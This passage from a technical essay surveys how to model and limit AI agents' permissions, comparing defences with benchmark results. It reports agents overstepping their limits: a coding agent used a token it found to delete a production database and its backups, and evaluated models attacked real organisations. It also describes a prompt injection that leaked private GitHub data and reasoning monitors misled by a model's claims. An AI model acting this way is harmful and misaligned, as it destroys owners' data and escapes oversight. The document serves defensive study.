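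They then asked the agent, as the account's owner would, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text and followed it. It read private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one. The pull request, which anyone could read, contained the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The owner had permitted all of these calls and would need them in ordinary work. An agent reads issues to sort bug reports, reads private files to work on private projects, and opens pull requests to fix bugs. All the tools worked as intended, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server.

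*GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison's commentary on the case, lists three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. A model that records only tools can flag this combination, and the warning is correct for this account. But like the coarsest model of the mail assistant, it gives the same warning whatever guards the owner installs.

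### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The operators had given Tymshare's compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records, although the user had no permission to write to them.

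A check on file names would not have solved this. Some users had legitimate reasons to write to files in that directory, and a list of forbidden names would have needed updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, but it became dangerous when the operators gave the compiler another permission.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own permission to write in the directory, with no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy prefers a capability system, in which the user passes the compiler a reference that both identifies the output file and authorises writing to it. A user who may not write to the billing file has no such reference to pass. The Unix shell passes similar references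 when it opens files for `cat`.

This remedy would help the GitHub agent if its owner gave it a reference to only the public repository. It helps less when a task needs both public and private repositories, because a language model receives the owner's request and a stranger's bug report as one stream of text. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program's freedom from confused deputy attacks. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which is about whether untrusted data can influence trusted results. A formal model that applies this idea to an agent has to record more than which tools the agent may call.

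### Rules on calls and arguments

Progent, a system for controlling agents' permissions, lets developers write rules that allow or forbid a call depending on its arguments, using comparisons or text patterns. The owner of the Pac-Man game could prevent the leak by allowing the agent to read only the game's repository. If the agent also needs private files, the owner could instead restrict pull requests to the game's repository, but this would not stop the leak, because that is where it went. A rule about one call does not take into account where the text of a pull request came from.

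Invariant Labs suggest a rule that compares calls and stops any session in which the agent uses two different repositories. This prevents the leak, but also stops an agent from copying a bug fix between two public projects. The rule covers only the GitHub actions on its list, so private data could still leave through a mail tool. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced a content check that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The check is not designed to detect other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

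Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, compared several defences on two sets of tests. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging, with 629 attack scenarios. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, in which an agent's next step often depends on what it has just read. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, including those for CaMeL, which labels data, and AuthGraph. Wang, Li and Tian built AuthGraph, so the results for Progent and CaMeL are a competitor's measurements.

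| Defence | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 54% | 39% | 53% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 61% | 2% | 7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 58% | 2% | 51% |

On AgentDojo, Progent stopped nearly all attacks with little loss in task completion, but this depended on the model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 64% of tasks without attacks but only 3% under attack. On AgentDyn, few attacks succeeded against Progent, but this is weak evidence that it blocks them, because the agent completed only 7% of its tasks and so had few opportunities to do harm.

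### Graphs of who influenced whom

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAgent, which records a whole sequence of calls as a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases. SEAgent adds an edge from an agent to a tool when the agent calls the tool, and an edge back when the tool returns a result. Messages between agents also become edges.

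Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trustworthy and private. The rules forbid certain paths through the graph. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a tool that performs a moderately or highly sensitive write or execute operation.

If an administrator labels GitHub issues as unfiltered and pull requests as moderately sensitive, this rule stops the leak. It also stops the agent from proposing a fix after reading a genuine bug report, even if no private data is involved. The graph records that the agent read one thing before writing another, and the rule treats this order as influence. A developer could configure SEAgent to ask the user instead of blocking the call, or add conditions on the call's arguments.

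On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced successful attacks from 39.14% to 0%. On a separate set of harmless tasks, Ji and colleagues found no false blocks in tasks that needed one or two tools, but two (5.13%) in tasks that needed three or more. In both cases the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues note that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these blocks. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would also let through instructions planted in an article.

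SEAgent clears both its graph and the agent's memory after each request. If the graph persisted, a web search in the morning could cause a false alarm about an unrelated request in the afternoon. If SEAgent cleared only the graph, planted text from the morning could stay in memory and take effect later without a visible path. When a later request needs earlier information, a memory component restores the relevant entries and their connections in the graph.

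The graph can also represent a confused deputy attack involving several agents. In one case study, a browser agent from an untrusted supplier has no permission to use the front door lock, so it asks a trusted agent to unlock the door. SEAgent blocks the call because the path from the browser agent through the trusted agent to the lock matches a forbidden pattern. This result is less well supported than the one on AgentDojo because Ji and colleagues had no large test set for such attacks.

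Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a permission graph that distinguishes the leak from the genuine bug fix. Its nodes are sources of information, such as users, files and tools, and R is the set of permitted connections between them. When an agent sends text x somewhere, their "data isolation" condition requires:

(s, s′) ∈ R for every source s of x and every destination s′.

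The leaked text came from a private repository and went to a public one. If R contains no connection from the private repository to the public one, the call breaks the rule. A fix that uses only the bug report and the public code can comply with it.

The condition needs a function that finds the sources of any text, and Siu and colleagues present theirs as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. In their example of a cooking assistant, the agent is the source of a question it writes. If a real system also treated the agent as the source of its summary of a private file, it would check only whether the agent may write to the public repository, and would miss the leak. An analyst would also have to separate permission to access a resource from permission for data to flow, because Siu and colleagues use the same edges for both. When an agent reads a file, the agent accesses the file,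 but the data flows from the file to the agent.

They define a confused deputy more narrowly than Hardy's story might suggest. In their definition, an authenticated user gets an agent to use a permission that the user lacks, for example by asking for every employee's salary. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would solve that problem but would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because the owner had permission for everything the agent did. Under their definitions, the leak is an indirect prompt injection because the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action did not serve the user's task.

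### Labels on data

CaMeL and Fides attach labels to pieces of data, so that a check can depend on what a message contains as well as on what the agent did earlier. CaMeL works in four steps:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and plans the tool calls.
2. A second model processes outside text but does not choose which tools to call.
3. An interpreter carries out the plan and records which earlier values each new value depends on.
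4. Before each call, the interpreter checks whether the policy lets those values go to that tool.

Fides, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tracks labels for the confidentiality and trustworthiness of data. It can store untrusted results in variables that the planning model does not read directly. When such systems combine pieces of data, the result normally takes the most restrictive of their labels, so a summary that draws on a private file and a public one is private.

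Labels give the right result for both GitHub examples. A bug fix that depends only on public text is labelled public, so the agent may publish it, and a pull request that contains private data is labelled private. But a language model can draw on everything in its context when it writes. If the system counts all of that text as a source, a single private file causes every later message to be labelled private, a problem known as label creep. CaMeL reduces label creep by keeping values separate, but its agent cannot freely change the plan in response to what the agent finds.

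In tests by Wang and colleagues, CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it reduced completed tasks from 79% to 53% and made tasks take about nine times as long. It completed no tasks on AgentDyn, which they think is because its strict data-flow rules do not suit open-ended tasks. They mention a completion rate of about 25% for Fides.

Attacks can still work against CaMeL despite its 0% on AgentDojo. Ji and colleagues describe a smart home whose owner asks the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using an identity number from a recent message. CaMeL planned to read the message and then grant access. But a guest had put a different number in the message, and CaMeL gave access to the guest. The calls and their order were right, and only the identity number was wrong. A policy that recorded who wrote each part of a message might have prevented this.

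GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the benefit of a guard depends on how often the unguarded model obeys planted instructions. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) tested three configurations of the newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on GitHub tasks. None of the 18 attacks in each trial succeeded, with or without a guard. This is encouraging, but if each attack had a 10% chance of success, all 18 would still fail in about 15% of such trials. Haiku also encountered only 12 of the attacks.

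In their trial with Qwen, an openly available model, 15 of 20 attacks made the agent send out a confidential report when it had no guard, and none did when it had one. But the agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks under attack, with or without a guard.

### Permissions inferred from the task

All these systems need somebody to supply rules or labels. FAVA, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, describe, has a language model infer them:

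1. The language model reads the task and fills in a structured record of its purpose, the data to protect, the actions, any conditions and the destinations. Each entry refers to the evidence for it.
2. Ordinary code turns this record into a permission graph.
3. An SMT solver, the kind of program that Zelkova uses, checks the graph against a policy.
4. A gateway allows or blocks the next action and adds what happens to the graph for later checks.

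One rule in the policy might be that no step may both hold secret data and have permission to send data over the network. FAVA represents it as

not (H[v, secret] and A[v, net:send]) for every step v.

H records which labels the data at a step carries, and A records which permissions the step has. The solver's result is reliable for the graph it receives, but Zhang and colleagues are clear that this guarantee doesn't cover how the graph is built. If the language model fails to label a file as secret, H will lack that label at that step, and the solver may approve a leak even though its result is correct for the graph it was given.

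FAVA blocked 98.9% of the harmful cases in their tests and made the right decision in 90.5% of all cases. These figures look less impressive beside a program that blocks everything:

| Test set | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed | Correct decisions by FAVA | Correct decisions if a program blocks everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
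| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

The first two sets consist of tasks in ordinary language. FAVA allowed only 3 of their 72 harmless cases and did slightly worse overall than blocking everything would have. Of its 566 blocks on these sets, 87.8% were correct, but 87.5% of all the cases were harmful, so a block from FAVA carried almost no information. This is partly by design, because the gateway blocks tasks that the language model has marked as sensitive or ambiguous even when the solver finds no violation.

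FAVA made no mistakes on the ActPlane sets, but the benchmark supplied the evidence for the recorded traces. This suggests that the solver works well and that building the graph is the main difficulty. In one failure, the language model mistook an offensive remark quoted in an agent's apology for new abuse. In another, it overlooked a project's rules about tests and exports. A better solver could not correct either error. Building the initial graph took 18.9 seconds on average, while a typical check took less than a millisecond.

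Wang and colleagues' system, AuthGraph, builds a provenance graph and an authorization graph. The provenance graph records what the agent did and where it seems to have got its information, including anything an attacker planted. A separate language model builds the authorization graph from the user's request and the list of tools. That model has not read any outside data, so planted text cannot influence it.

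AuthGraph then compares the two. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. The authorization graph may require the flight number to come from the flight search. If an attacker plants a flight number in a hotel listing and the agent tries to book it, AuthGraph blocks the booking because the number is not among the flight results. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on where arguments came from, the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded rose from 1% to 18%. Tracking the source of arguments was therefore worthwhile, and AuthGraph still completed nearly as many tasks as an unguarded agent (see the table of defences).

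AuthGraph's protection is weaker when the user's request depends on outside text. If the owner of the Pac-Man game asks the agent to fix the open issues, the planning model cannot determine in advance what the fixes will require. AuthGraph lets it extend the plan after reading the issues, but only with tools that it listed earlier. That list would have to include the tools for reading files and opening pull requests, which the leak used. Preventing the leak would then depend on whether the plan also limited which repositories the agent could read. AuthGraph would not detect a false flight number that an attacker had put into the flight search itself, because the number would come from the expected source. The language model may also misinterpret the user's request when it writes the original plan, even though an attacker cannot influence that plan.

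### Permissions that run out

Some rules depend on what has already happened. Zhang and colleagues examined instruction files for coding agents in public GitHub projects and found rules about order in 90% of the projects, such as running tests before committing a change. Limits on use also depend on history, so a model without memory can list the calls that a policy allows but cannot represent a permission that an agent may use only once.

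Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which an agent may delete object A once and object B once. The system searches a list of permissions in order and uses up the first that fits. The first permission allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object.

| Attempted sequence | Original permissions | After widening the first permission |
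|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then B | Allowed | Second deletion blocked |
| A, then A | Second deletion blocked | Allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent cannot delete B but can delete A again. So adding an object to a permission blocked a legitimate sequence and allowed a forbidden one. A model without memory cannot show either effect, because both versions of the policy allow the same two calls, "delete A" and "delete B".

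A better rule for choosing which permission to use up would help in this case but not in general. Suppose an agent has one permission to delete A or B and another to delete A or C, and it deletes A first. If the system uses up the first permission, the agent cannot delete B next, and if the system uses up the second, the agent cannot delete C. The system has to choose before the agent requests its next deletion.

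Agenra is a policy language that keeps a record of used permissions. When somebody changes a policy, it tries to prove that every sequence the old policy allowed is still possible. The proof pairs each state of the old record with a state of the new one. Whenever the old policy can allow a call, the new policy must also allow it, and the resulting states must again form a pair. The widened permission fails this test because, after the agent deletes A, the old record still allows it to delete B but the new one does not.

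Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test this method. It approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. Approval does not show that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second copy to go out. Agenra has to search for such violations separately, and the search grows quickly with the length of the sequences. For an application with six tools, searching all sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds and covered 66,575 nodes. Searching up to eight events took about two and a half minutes and covered 12.3 million nodes.

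The record also has to match how the real system counts. Agenra approved a past change to Dyad, a tool for building applications, that doubled the free allowance from five messages to ten. Dyad restores the allowance when a message fails, but Agenra's model does not, so the proof covers only messages that succeed. The proof also assumes that calls happen one at a time.

Several agents may share one permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, considers an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. If each of them receives permission to buy one item, they can buy two without exceeding their individual limits. The system can prevent this by reserving the item for one of them in a single indivisible step. Retries can also lead to duplicate purchases. Ordinary software gives repeated attempts the same identifier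 so that a shop can recognise a duplicate order. A language model may respond to a timeout by changing the order or switching to another shop, and the second attempt then no longer looks like a repeat of the first.

### From an approved policy to real effects

Even when each of these models is correct, a restriction can be lost as it passes from one part of a system to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues the agent a credential with only the permission "may send mail". The mail server checks that the credential is genuine and delivers the summary to Bob.

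Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this system breaks:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) contains every effect those controls allow. The abstraction α translates these effects into the policy's terms, such as "sends the summary to Alice", and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Under the condition, the user must have approved every effect the controls allow. Controls that block some approved actions still satisfy it, though they prevent some useful work. To express limits on repeated use, both sets must contain whole histories instead of single effects.

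A computer can check this condition if the policy and the tool descriptions are written in a sufficiently restricted language, much as Cedar's design makes its policies easier to analyse. Two further requirements are harder to meet. The agent must have no way to act outside the controls, and α must be an over-approximation. If an address belongs to a mailing list, α must include every member of the list. In the mail assistant's firm, Alice's forgotten forwarding rule sends her mail to Bob, so α must also include Bob among the recipients of any message to her. If α leaves Bob out, the condition appears to hold even though Bob still receives the mail.

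Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts" to provide the information α needs. A contract lists the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the possible recipients and the changes it may make to other systems. A checker can compare these effects with the approved policy before each call. The survey also proposes choosing among plans by the permissions they need.

The contract's level of detail determines which errors the checker makes. If the contract for opening a pull request states only that the tool adds a proposed change to a repository, it omits that other people can read the change, and the checker would miss the GitHub leak. If the contract states that the tool may send anything the agent has read to anyone, the checker would catch the leak, but it would also block every harmless pull request that the agent opened after reading a private file. A more useful contract would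 specify that the tool discloses the text of the change to everyone who can read that repository. The checker would then have to determine who can read the repository at the time of the call and where the text came from.

In their tests, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool that deleted several objects at once but whose description listed fewer deletions than it performed. As a result, Agenra allowed a deletion that the policy did not cover. Metere warns about the same error in agent skills.

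A contract that is correct today may also become incomplete if a supplier changes the tool. For example, the tool might start forwarding its data to an outside service while keeping the same name and arguments. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that the system check again whether the user's original permission covers what the tool now does.

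## A deleted database and a test network that was not closed

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers rely on. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Unlike the GitHub leak, which needed an attacker to plant instructions, the deletion involved no attacker. Secondary accounts disagree about the credential the agent used, so this section starts from what the two companies themselves wrote.

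### The deletion at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, on servers rented from the hosting company Railway.

1. The agent came across a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway "volume", which is a storage disk.
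2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway one deletion request. Railway's system asked for no confirmation, and nine seconds later the production database was gone.
4. The backups on the same volume disappeared with it.

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Railway's chief executive later restored the missing data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane.

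The two companies disagree about whether customers could limit a Railway token's access. Crane writes that nobody can limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root". Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. The token in this case covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the customer had "granted" the AI a token with full permissions, but Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the agent found it in a file.

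Crane seems to be wrong that every token has the same scope, but a narrower token might not have saved the database. If PocketOS needed the token to manage its production services' domains, the token had to work in production. Abdelwahab lists no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, so a token that could manage production domains could probably have deleted production volumes too.

### The graph the owners had in mind

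Crane's account suggests that the owners' picture differed from the real system in two places:

| Edge | As the owners saw it | As it was |
|---|---|---|
| Agent → staging system | Yes | Yes |
| Agent → token | Yes | Yes |
| Token → web domains | Yes | Yes |
| Token → deleting the production volume | No | Yes |
| Deleting the volume → losing its backups | No | Yes |

The owners' model would have given a different answer if it had distinguished what PocketOS made the token for from what Railway would accept from anyone who held it. The model had a single action, "use the domain token", which the owners considered harmless. That action covered both adding a domain and deleting a volume, so a sound model would have marked it as dangerous. The owners could have split the action by operation, or assumed that the token could do anything until somebody had checked. The second policy causes false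 alarms about tokens that are limited, but an owner can dismiss each one by looking up the token's scope.

More detail about the agent's instructions would not have helped. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a warning in the prompt does not reduce what an agent can reach with its credentials.

The action "delete a volume" was also too coarse, because whether a deletion could be undone depended on how it was made. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, an employee explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website. A deletion made through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions.

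Railway could recover the data because it kept separate copies offsite, which the agent could not reach. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe a similar case from February 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club along with its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. In the paper's experiments, agents also deleted backups stored beside the data. Of 392 trials with a permanent loss under default settings, only a backup copy was lost in 215. In one task, the agent was told to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the copy. Agents also deleted the copy when asked to free disk space.

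### The connection nobody had drawn

In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered a different kind of gap. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs of security tests. Each test gives a model a fictional target to break into and a hidden piece of text to retrieve. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had known about the connection. In six runs, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations.

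The engineers' graph had edges from the test machine to the simulated targets and none leading out. As with Alice's forwarding rule, they could have described every account and program in the simulated network without finding the open connection. The owners of PocketOS knew about the token, and a closer look at it would have revealed the danger, but in the test network somebody had to test the boundary. Anthropic lists checks that might have exposed the problem, such as validating every path to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs while they ran.

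The first review had a gap of the same kind. It covered only the runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet, but other runs could reach it too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth incident among the runs that the review missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public addresses. This search did not require knowing which machines had a connection. Claude examined the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged and found no other incidents as serious as these four.

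### Blast radius

Security teams call the damage that can spread from one failure its "blast radius". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines it as everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorisation decision. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, turn the idea into a number for stolen credentials. If w(v) is the importance of a resource v, the blast radius of a node x is

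BR(x) = Σ w(v), summed over every v reachable from x.

Suppose PocketOS gives its staging system a weight of 1, its web domains 2, its production database 50 and its backups 50. The agent's blast radius is then 3 on the owners' graph and 103 on the real one. The formula is the same for both, so the score is accurate only if the graph's edges are. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) considers underestimates the worse error, because they move the most important assets down the list of things to protect.

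To compare designs, Taipale and Lainio multiply each node's blast radius by the probability that an attacker compromises it, then add the results. This counts a resource twice if two credentials lead to it, so the total is an upper bound on the expected damage. If two credentials each have an independent 10% chance of theft and both lead to a database with weight 50, the total is 10 and the expected damage is 9.5. If each chance is 50%, the total is 50 and the expected damage is 37.5.

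Adding weights also hides what made the PocketOS case so serious. An agent that can delete a database and its only backup scores 100. So does an agent that can delete two databases whose backups are safe elsewhere, although its owner can recover. An analyst can represent the difference by adding a node, "no copy left", that an agent reaches only by deleting both copies. The salary list in the attack graph worked the same way, since an intruder needed both servers to read it.

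### How often agents have and use too much access

Figures on excess permissions are indirect. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. Of these, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets users grant an application limited access. A fixed key can have a narrow scope, so these figures measure how tools authenticate, not how much each key permits. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) audited coding agents and found that every program an agent started inherited the agent's credentials, and that all tools were available by default.

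Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe a team of three developers who had turned off their agents' approval prompts on machines with access to production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. The tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything and the company did not treat the deletions as incidents. Salomon and colleagues argue that the company should still have recorded a vulnerability, since nothing would have stopped the same agents from deleting an important table. A rule against one command would also not prevent an agent from causing the same damage with a different one.

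Several research groups have measured how often agents use more access than they need. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios. In each, the agent has three narrow tools and three broader ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The narrow tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. An agent fails if it uses a broader tool within five turns while it still has an untried narrow one.

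Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, when a credential did not work, the agent at PocketOS searched for another.

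Ordinary safety training did not stop models from choosing needlessly broad tools. One method cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful behaviour on a standard test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's failures to 27%. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added each tool's privilege level to its description. This reduced failures by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models only delayed using a broad tool until they had tried all the narrow ones.

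An agent can also exceed its authority with a perfectly ordinary tool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases of this and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task has three parts:

- the user's instruction;
- the criteria for completing it;
- a list of actions that the instruction does not authorise.

In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent is allowed to read the forum but not to post there under the user's name. The test environment does not block the forbidden actions, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions.

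Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, made 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of them, the agent took an action on the forbidden list. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to take forbidden actions more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%).

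The study design used by Zhang and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built every task around a known way of overstepping, and everyday tasks may offer fewer opportunities to overstep. However, they counted only the actions on each task's list, so the agents may also have overstepped in other ways. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate of 19.51% for coding agents on harmless requests, but its scenarios were also designed to provoke overstepping.

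Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in an ordinary database table to test what an agent with restricted access would do if it came across it. Their small open models used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but they seldom saw it. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. A graph of the restricted account's permissions would contain no route to administrator rights, even though the account could read the table that held the password.

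### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Zhou and Zhang argue that for agents it has to begin with the choice of plan, because what a task requires depends on how the agent decides to do it. Suppose an agent must write a report from approved records. It can process them locally, or collect broader data and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions. A tool that removes unnecessary permissions would then remove nothing, even though the agent could write the report without the outside access.

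They propose that the agent look for a plan π that satisfies

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G.

Here g is the goal, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it to a required quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions the user has granted. If no plan qualifies, the agent can ask for specific additional permissions, offer a more modest result or seek clarification.

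At PocketOS, the agent could have asked Crane for the right credential without any new permissions. Instead, it deleted a production volume, which Crane had not asked it to do. The condition excludes the deletion only if G describes what the user delegated. If G had included everything the agent's credentials made possible, the deletion would have satisfied the condition, because the token permitted it.

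A(π) can be wrong too. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. On that assumption the plan might have seemed to fit the grant, which is why Zhou and Zhang also want effect contracts for tools.

Comparing plans is harder when neither needs strictly fewer permissions than the other. One may require access to sensitive local files, while the other discloses less sensitive data to an outside firm. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans with their trade-offs instead of putting them in a single ranking. An agent may also have to explore before it knows which plans exist, so Zhou and Zhang propose granting limited access for this first and deciding on any further access afterwards.

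### Whether the agents were at fault

One could object that this blames the map for what the agents did. A careful contractor who found a master key in a drawer would not use it to demolish a room. This is part of Crane's complaint, since the agent broke rules it had been given.

Anthropic moved towards this objection in assessing its own incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to the "confession" Crane obtained from the agent at PocketOS.

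Anthropic's strongest evidence came from rerunning parts of the incidents with altered information. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In the reruns, the model behaved almost the same when given clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

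None of the original prompts had stated which systems the models could attack. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that such statements can affect whether an agent exceeds its task. When they removed the description of what the user had authorised, the share of runs in which the coding agent Claude Code did so rose from 0% to 17.1%.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute more clearly separates what an agent does from what it can reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions, so an overlooked connection does not explain them.

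The objection is therefore right about conduct, but the map is still just as important. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended. Better conduct makes harm rarer but doesn't rule it out. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Even a tiny rate can produce incidents when there are many runs. The three incidents found in July came from 6 of 141,006 runs. Removing a connection prevents harm through it whatever the agent intends. Conduct matters most where the agent needs the connection for its work and nobody can remove it.

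A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistakes. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the three incidents from July. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated led them to conclude that nothing real had been harmed.

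## Approval prompts for coding agents

If an agent's work requires a connection that can't be removed, its owner can still make the agent ask before each use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way. It runs on the user's own computer, and according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the first version could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a command or go online. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions a few exceptions for commands that program analysis could recognise as safe, such as `echo` and `cat`.

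### One question per command

This rule amounts to a very fine model of the agent's power. It treats each exact wording of a command as a separate action, which the user marks as allowed or forbidden when it comes up. It resembles the exact-text model of the mail assistant, with a person supplying the missing rule about which texts matter. The software needs no labels or list of dangers, so it cannot get them wrong, but the user has to judge each command once.

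The wording of a command is often the wrong detail to record, because a user has to look beyond the prompt to judge the command's effects. The effects of `python clean.py` depend on what the script contains, and `rm -r build` may delete temporary files or the only copy of something.

Anthropic considered the approach workable because most users of Claude Code are developers who can read shell commands. But within weeks it noticed "approval fatigue", with users paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

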